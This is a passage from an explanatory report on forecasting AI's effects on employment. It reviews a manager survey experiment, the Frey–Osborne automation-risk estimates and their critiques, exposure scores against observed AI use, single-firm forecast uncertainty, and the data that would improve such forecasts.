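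Before reading about the tasks, about 31 per cent of the managers had also said they expected AI to lead them to hire fewer entry-level employees over the next two years, while 5.5 per cent expected to hire more. For experienced employees, 25 per cent expected to hire fewer and 10 per cent expected to hire more. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people, who can supervise it, but more managers expected a decrease than an increase for both groups. These are shares of firms, so a few firms that hire many more people could outweigh a larger number that hire slightly fewer.

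### Does the firm matter?

The effect of task complexity did not differ significantly by firm size (*p* = 0.43) or between the two sectors (*p* = 0.30). A *p*-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. However, the experiment provides little support for concluding that the firm hardly matters.

Comparisons between subgroups are much less precise than the main result. The effect for the whole sample has a standard error of 0.066 points. The standard error for the difference in effect between two equal halves of the sample is about twice as large, or 0.13. If complexity really lowered the rating by 0.41 points in manufacturing and 0.67 in the information economy, the test would fail to detect the difference about half the time. Each comparison between two of three size groups is even less precise.

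The test compares only how much task complexity changes the answers of large and small firms, so even a precise test would not show whether large firms are more willing to replace juniors with AI. For example, ratings might fall from 3.6 to 3.1 at large firms and from 2.8 to 2.3 at small ones. The effect of complexity would be half a point in both groups, even though large firms were much more inclined to use AI for both kinds of task.

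The scenario also required every manager to assume a lasting need for extra capacity, so the experiment cannot show how differences in market demand would change their plans.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that the firm does matter. Ratings were 0.26 points higher for each additional type of AI application a firm already used, so two more types made about as much difference as the complexity of the task. Firms with at least 100 employees were the most likely to expect less hiring, and 43 per cent of those in the information economy expected to hire fewer entry-level staff.

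Expectations also varied with revenue. Among firms whose revenue had fallen and was expected to fall again, 42 per cent expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5 per cent of firms whose revenue was neither steadily falling nor steadily rising. Growing firms were more likely than this middle group to expect an increase, but also more likely to expect a decrease. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and revenue was not assigned at random. A firm that cannot sell more may use AI to save on staff, as the task model predicts, but its manager may also blame AI for a hiring freeze that falling orders would have caused anyway.

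## Predicting employment from what is known about tasks and firms

Executives forecast employment at their own firms, but governments and journalists want forecasts for whole occupations and countries. Researchers usually make these forecasts by listing the tasks in each occupation and judging which of them a machine could do. The best-known estimate of this kind, from 2013, was that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Enough time has passed to compare it with what happened.

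### What a prediction has to specify

A prediction such as "AI will eliminate a tenth of bookkeeping jobs" can be checked only if it specifies an outcome (employees, hours, vacancies or pay), a group of people, a date and a comparison. The comparison causes the most confusion. Suppose that over five years the number of bookkeepers falls by 2 per cent, while employment in other occupations grows by 6 per cent. Bookkeeping has then shrunk by 7.5 per cent relative to other occupations (0.98 / 1.06 = 0.925). If employers would have wanted 3 per cent more bookkeepers without AI, the effect of AI is a fall of about 5 per cent (0.98 / 1.03 = 0.95).

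Most people care about the last figure, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check a forecast of the number of bookkeepers, or of their number relative to other occupations, but either forecast may come true for reasons unrelated to AI.

A "risk" of automation is even harder to test, because a job that survives may still have been at risk. But risk scores for many occupations can be tested together, since occupations with high scores should do worse on average than those with low scores.

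### Where the 47 per cent came from

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne produced the figure. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) goes through their method step by step. Frey and Osborne chose 70 of 702 occupations and, with a group of machine-learning experts at a workshop in Oxford, labelled each one as fully automatable or not. They labelled 37 as automatable. They then related these labels to nine characteristics of the work, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, which they expected to hold automation back. They used this relationship to calculate a probability of automation for each of the 702 occupations. If the probability was at least 0.7, they counted everyone in the occupation as at high risk.

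Coelli and Borland found problems at most of these steps. They objected to the label for accountants and auditors, whose work includes interpreting accounts and interviewing staff, although this objection has weakened as language models have improved. Occupations that require manual dexterity had higher probabilities than others, the opposite of what one would expect if dexterity is a barrier to automation. The cut-off of 0.7 is also arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.5 would put 64 per cent of jobs at high risk, and a cut-off of 0.9 would put 31 per cent at high risk.

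Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could technically be automated, and the only timeframe they gave was "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs "will actually be automated", but many readers took the figure as a forecast. When asked seven years after publication whether he stood by it, Frey himself told the New Statesman that it was the most methodologically solid prediction available.

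Melanie Arntz and co-authors estimated a much lower figure, 9 per cent. They argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks, so a machine that could replace one bookkeeper might not be able to replace another. They used a survey of individual workers' tasks to estimate how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with those tasks, then calculated a new probability for each worker.

Much of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent may come from averaging, because the survey behind the lower figure sorts workers into only 39 broad occupational groups. Suppose that one group contains two equally large occupations, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25. Frey and Osborne's method puts half of the group's workers at high risk. If the survey data do not separate the two occupations, every worker gets a probability of about 0.6 and nobody is at high risk. Coelli and Borland therefore doubt that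 the 9 per cent proves that differences within occupations protect most jobs, as economists often claim. The lower figure also depends on the same 70 labels, because Arntz and co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities.

### How the early forecasts have fared

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with American employment over the following five years. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) made the same comparison for a later period in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, and the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* made a similar one across countries.

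| Study | Place and period | Employment in high-risk occupations | Employment in low-risk occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | United States, 2013–2018 | +7% | +11% (all others) |
| OECD | Several countries, about a decade from 2012 | +6% | +18% |
| Broady and colleagues | United States, 2019–2024 | −3% | +2% |

High-risk occupations did worse in all three comparisons, so the scores ranked occupations fairly well, but they did not predict total employment. Employment grew in every country that the OECD studied. It grew faster in countries where more jobs had been at high risk, so using the scores to rank countries would have put them in the wrong order.

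Even as a ranking of occupations, the scores added little to what economists already knew. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into four groups by whether the work was routine and whether it was manual. Employment in routine office and sales occupations grew by about 1 per cent, compared with 11 or 12 per cent in the other three groups. Once Coelli and Borland controlled for these groups, Frey and Osborne's probabilities were no longer a statistically significant predictor of employment growth. Personal care aides, for example, had high risk scores, but their numbers rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

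The averages for 2019 to 2024 are fragile. Broady and colleagues matched only 36 high-risk occupations and gave each the same weight, however many people it employed. Employment fell by 51 per cent among telemarketers and rose by 131 per cent among fashion models. Without the models, the average fall would be about 6 per cent instead of 3. The low-risk average, from the Chicago Fed's slides on the study, covers just 19 occupations.

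Broady and colleagues also used a newer score, based on what people ask Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot to do. Employment grew by 4 per cent in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1 per cent in those with the lowest. This is weak evidence that AI helped, because the pandemic hit the low-scoring occupations harder. Their employment fell by 9.5 per cent in 2020, compared with 4.2 per cent in the high-scoring ones, and had not fully recovered by 2024.

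A forecast can also look better than it is if the trend it predicts had already begun. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, report that conditions in exposed occupations had begun to worsen before the technology behind the exposure score was in wide use. A 2022 prediction that those jobs would suffer could therefore have been right even if AI had little to do with it.

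### From exposure to employment

Exposure affects employment only after a series of further steps, and a forecast based on exposure alone leaves them all out:

1. The technology can do the task well enough.
2. The firm adopts it and hands the task over.
3. The firm's costs fall.
4. Customers receive part of the saving, as a lower price or a better product.
5. Sales rise.
6. The firm moves, hires or dismisses workers, and those who leave look for work elsewhere.

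The share of work that AI displaces can be much smaller than the share it could do. Suppose AI could do 40 per cent of the work in an occupation, 30 per cent of the workers are at firms that adopt it, and those firms hand over a quarter of the work it could do. The displaced task share is then 3 per cent (0.40 × 0.30 × 0.25), before any effect on prices and sales.

The best evidence on adoption comes from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 5,000 Americans in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation and reported which ones they did and which ones generative AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs.

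Exposure scores explain between 0.6 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Even among the three versions of the GPT-4 score by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors, the share explained ranges from 4.5 per cent for the version that assumes the most limited AI to 50 per cent for the one that assumes the most capable.

Some of the predictions were far off. The most capable version of the score implied that 54 per cent of receptionists would be using generative AI, but only 8 per cent were. For medical secretaries, the figures were 61 and 17 per cent. For construction equipment operators, the score implied 20 per cent, but 61 per cent used it. Bick and colleagues suggest that fixed procedures and rules on confidential data limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more autonomy can try things out. If so, some of the occupations that look most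 exposed may be among the slower to change.

Workers with the same job title also differ widely in how much they use AI. Occupations in which fewer than half of workers use generative AI account for about 60 per cent of employment, and no task has a rate of use above 70 per cent. Occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI, and an occupation's exposure score explains less than a tenth. Some people use it for many of their tasks and others for none. People who had been using it six months earlier used it for more tasks than recent adopters did, so use may spread further within jobs as workers gain experience. But Bick and colleagues asked what AI helps with, so they measured its use in tasks that workers still do.

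Their survey also casts doubt on measures built from records of AI conversations, such as the Copilot score and the index of Claude use in the ADP payroll study. The software that sorts conversations into tasks relies on their text, usually without data on the user's occupation. It classified more than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 per cent of workers. A lawyer who asks for help with the wording of a contract may therefore appear in the data as an editor.

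In *AI and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to hiring. They used nearly all online vacancies in the United States from 2010 to 2018, and calculated each workplace's exposure to AI from the occupations it was recruiting for at the start. They excluded the information and professional services sectors, which supply AI to others. On their preferred score, a workplace with exposure one standard deviation above average advertised about 16 per cent more AI jobs by the end of the period and 14 per cent fewer other jobs. The fall in other vacancies came after 2014, when AI recruitment rose sharply, which supports a link with AI. However, there was no consistent fall with another exposure score.

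They found no effect on employment or wages in more exposed occupations, or on employment in more exposed industries. One reason is that exposure accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how fast AI recruitment grew. By a rough calculation, AI adoption driven by exposure reduced other hiring in finance by about 1 per cent over eight years, too little to show up in national statistics. The industry data also stopped in 2016, before much of the growth in AI.

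According to a footnote, workplaces that recruited more AI specialists also recruited more people for other jobs, although workplaces with higher exposure to AI recruited fewer. This result matters more for forecasting, because a forecaster would have predicted less hiring from firms' exposure to AI and more from the same firms' adoption of it. The predictions would have differed because most adoption had causes other than exposure, and growing firms probably did much of it.

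The later steps can fail too. French manufacturers kept part of the saving from new equipment as profit, and the time that software engineers saved on writing code went largely into reviewing it.

### How uncertain a forecast for one firm is

Suppose that a forecaster has solved the problem of adoption, and knows that a firm will automate exactly 10 per cent of labour's tasks. The labour share is 0.6 and the substitution between tasks is 0.5, as in the earlier worked example. The formula for a single firm then gives these changes in employment:

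| Demand elasticity | Cost saving of 10% | Cost saving of 20% | Cost saving of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9.1% | −8.2% | −6.4% |
| 5 | −7.3% | −4.6% | +0.8% |
| 8 | −5.5% | −1.0% | +8.0% |

A firm with 1,000 employees could end up with 909 or 1,080 under plausible values of the demand elasticity and the saving per task. Estimates of the demand elasticity for manufacturers range from a little under 4 to about 10, and it can be close to 1 when a whole industry automates together. Estimates of the saving from robots range from 30 to 70 per cent per task, while software that an employee has to check may save much less.

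The forecaster also needs to know how much of the saving customers receive. If the firm in the bottom right corner of the table keeps half of its productivity gain as profit, the scale effect halves and the 8 per cent gain becomes a loss of 1.6 per cent. If the displaced task share could be as high as 20 per cent, the range of possible outcomes widens further in both directions, from −18 to +16 per cent. Better exposure scores would reduce only the uncertainty about the displaced task share.

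### A forecast from two centuries of technology

Liu and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by forecasting only how demand will shift between occupations. They estimate one of the central parameters of the model of mean exposure and concentration from their data on patents and employment, then use the model to simulate ten years of progress in AI. In the twentieth century, technology shifted labour demand towards occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. They expect AI to reverse part of this shift.

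In the main simulation, demand for the occupations with the most education falls by 0.65 per cent a year relative to those with the least, or about 6 per cent over the decade. The largest losses, however, are in occupations that require an average amount of education. Demand for clerical and technical occupations falls by 0.85 per cent a year relative to middle-wage occupations, and demand for managers by 0.59 per cent. Demand for occupations that employ mostly women falls by 0.53 per cent a year relative to those that employ mostly men.

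The direction of the result follows largely from the assumption that AI replaces people in cognitive tasks. Liu and colleagues treat these tasks as fully exposed if they take less than a year to learn, half exposed if they take one to five years, and not exposed if they take longer. When they use the GPT-4 exposure score instead, the gap between high- and low-education occupations nearly doubles, to 1.21 per cent a year. That score is also based on what a language model can do, so the check does not test what would happen if AI became good at physical work. In a published comment on the paper, William Kerr points to heavy investment in linking AI with robots. He writes that if robots are included, "all bets are off" as to which occupations face the greatest threat.

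Liu and colleagues' assumption that AI replaces people equally easily in all kinds of task is also questionable. They use a single value estimated from past technology, but in their own results for 1960 to 2020, exposure of cognitive tasks reduced employment only about half as much as the same exposure of manual tasks, at least in the simplest version of the analysis. If AI replaces cognitive work no more readily than earlier software did, the shift away from educated workers will be smaller than they forecast.

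Costs may have the opposite effect. In the simulation, the price of AI falls by 14 per cent a year, as computer prices did between 1984 and 2015, for a total fall of 78 per cent in ten years. The list of tasks that AI can do stays the same. If AI learns to do the cognitive tasks that now take people more than five years to master, highly educated workers will probably lose more than the simulation implies.

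Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out new kinds of work. Kerr gives smartphones as an example. In the mid-2000s, a well-informed observer might have listed payments and navigation among the tasks that phones would take over. Few would have guessed that the largest effect on the workforce would come from ride-hailing, which combines the two and employs drivers.

It is too early to judge the forecast, but the first figures are similar in size to it. In the ADP payrolls, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has grown roughly half a percentage point a year more slowly than overall employment since late 2022. The forecast uses different groups, and some of the gap may have nothing to do with AI. Young workers in exposed jobs did far worse than this average, but a forecast for whole occupations does not separate workers by age.

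### Scores that go out of date

An exposure score describes the technology of a particular date. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the most cited scores, those of Eloundou and co-authors, describe what a language model could do in early 2023, and that later users often leave out the date. Frey and Osborne's scores are also out of date. Frey and Osborne treated creative and social work as hard to automate, but writing, programming and customer service are now among the occupations where people use AI most successfully.

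AI is changing faster than studies of employment can follow. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR (November 2026) tracked the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For tasks that are mostly in software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. At that rate, a study that scores tasks today and is published in two years would describe systems limited to tasks a hundredth as long as those that the systems then in use could complete. The pace may differ outside software, and a firm needs a model to succeed more than half the time before it hands over a task.

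Progress in AI also changes what a given score means. The GPT-4 score does not separate tasks that AI speeds up from tasks that it takes over. Once a task has the maximum score, further progress leaves the score unchanged, even if that progress causes someone to lose their job.

Scoring the tasks again with newer models can change the results for reasons other than progress in AI. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), seven language models rated nearly 17,000 tasks. They put 12 to 24 per cent in the category where AI saves time only with additional software or capabilities, compared with 41 per cent in the original scores. They also rated more tasks as not exposed. AI had not become less capable, so the change must reflect how the models judge tasks and what instructions they receive. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) averages the ratings of eight models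 to reduce this problem, and states that its scores apply only to the AI systems of late 2025 and early 2026.

Agreement between scores can be misleading too. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. Its scores correlate at about 0.91 with those of Eloundou and co-authors, but the correlation drops to about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. Both sets of scores rate office work as more exposed than bricklaying, but they agree much less on which kinds of office work are more exposed.

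An old score may still rank occupations well. The score that best predicts who used generative AI in 2025 and 2026 dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes, Edward Felten and co-authors built it by asking 2,000 online workers which human abilities various AI applications could be used for. Broad differences between occupations change slowly, even when the technology changes quickly. A forecaster can therefore trust an old score's ranking of occupations more than any date or number of jobs derived from it.

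### Which data would help most

The table for a single firm suggests collecting data on demand first. If the elasticity of demand is 2, employment falls by 6 to 9 per cent whatever the cost saving, so a forecaster who knows the elasticity can roughly predict the change without knowing the saving. If it is 8, employment could change by anything from −5.5 to +8 per cent, depending on the saving. Researchers can estimate elasticities before a new technology arrives, using prices and sales that firms already record. They would need separate estimates for a firm that automates alone and for an industry whose firms automate together.

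Where demand is elastic, the most useful additional data would be the cost of each task before and after automation, including the cost of the time people spend checking the machine's work. Only firms that have already adopted the technology can supply these data. Early adopters' figures may overstate what other firms would save, because the firms with most to gain tend to adopt first, so researchers would also need costs from later adopters.

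To predict when employment will change and for whom, researchers need data that link tasks, firms and people. Bick and colleagues know from an American survey which tasks workers use AI for, but they cannot track employment at the workers' firms. The Danish registers cover every employee and employer over time, but the official survey linked to them records only whether a firm uses AI, not which tasks it has handed over to AI. If Statistics Denmark asked a sample of employees the American survey's questions about tasks each year, and also asked which tasks they no longer do, researchers could link the answers to wages, company sales and later jobs.
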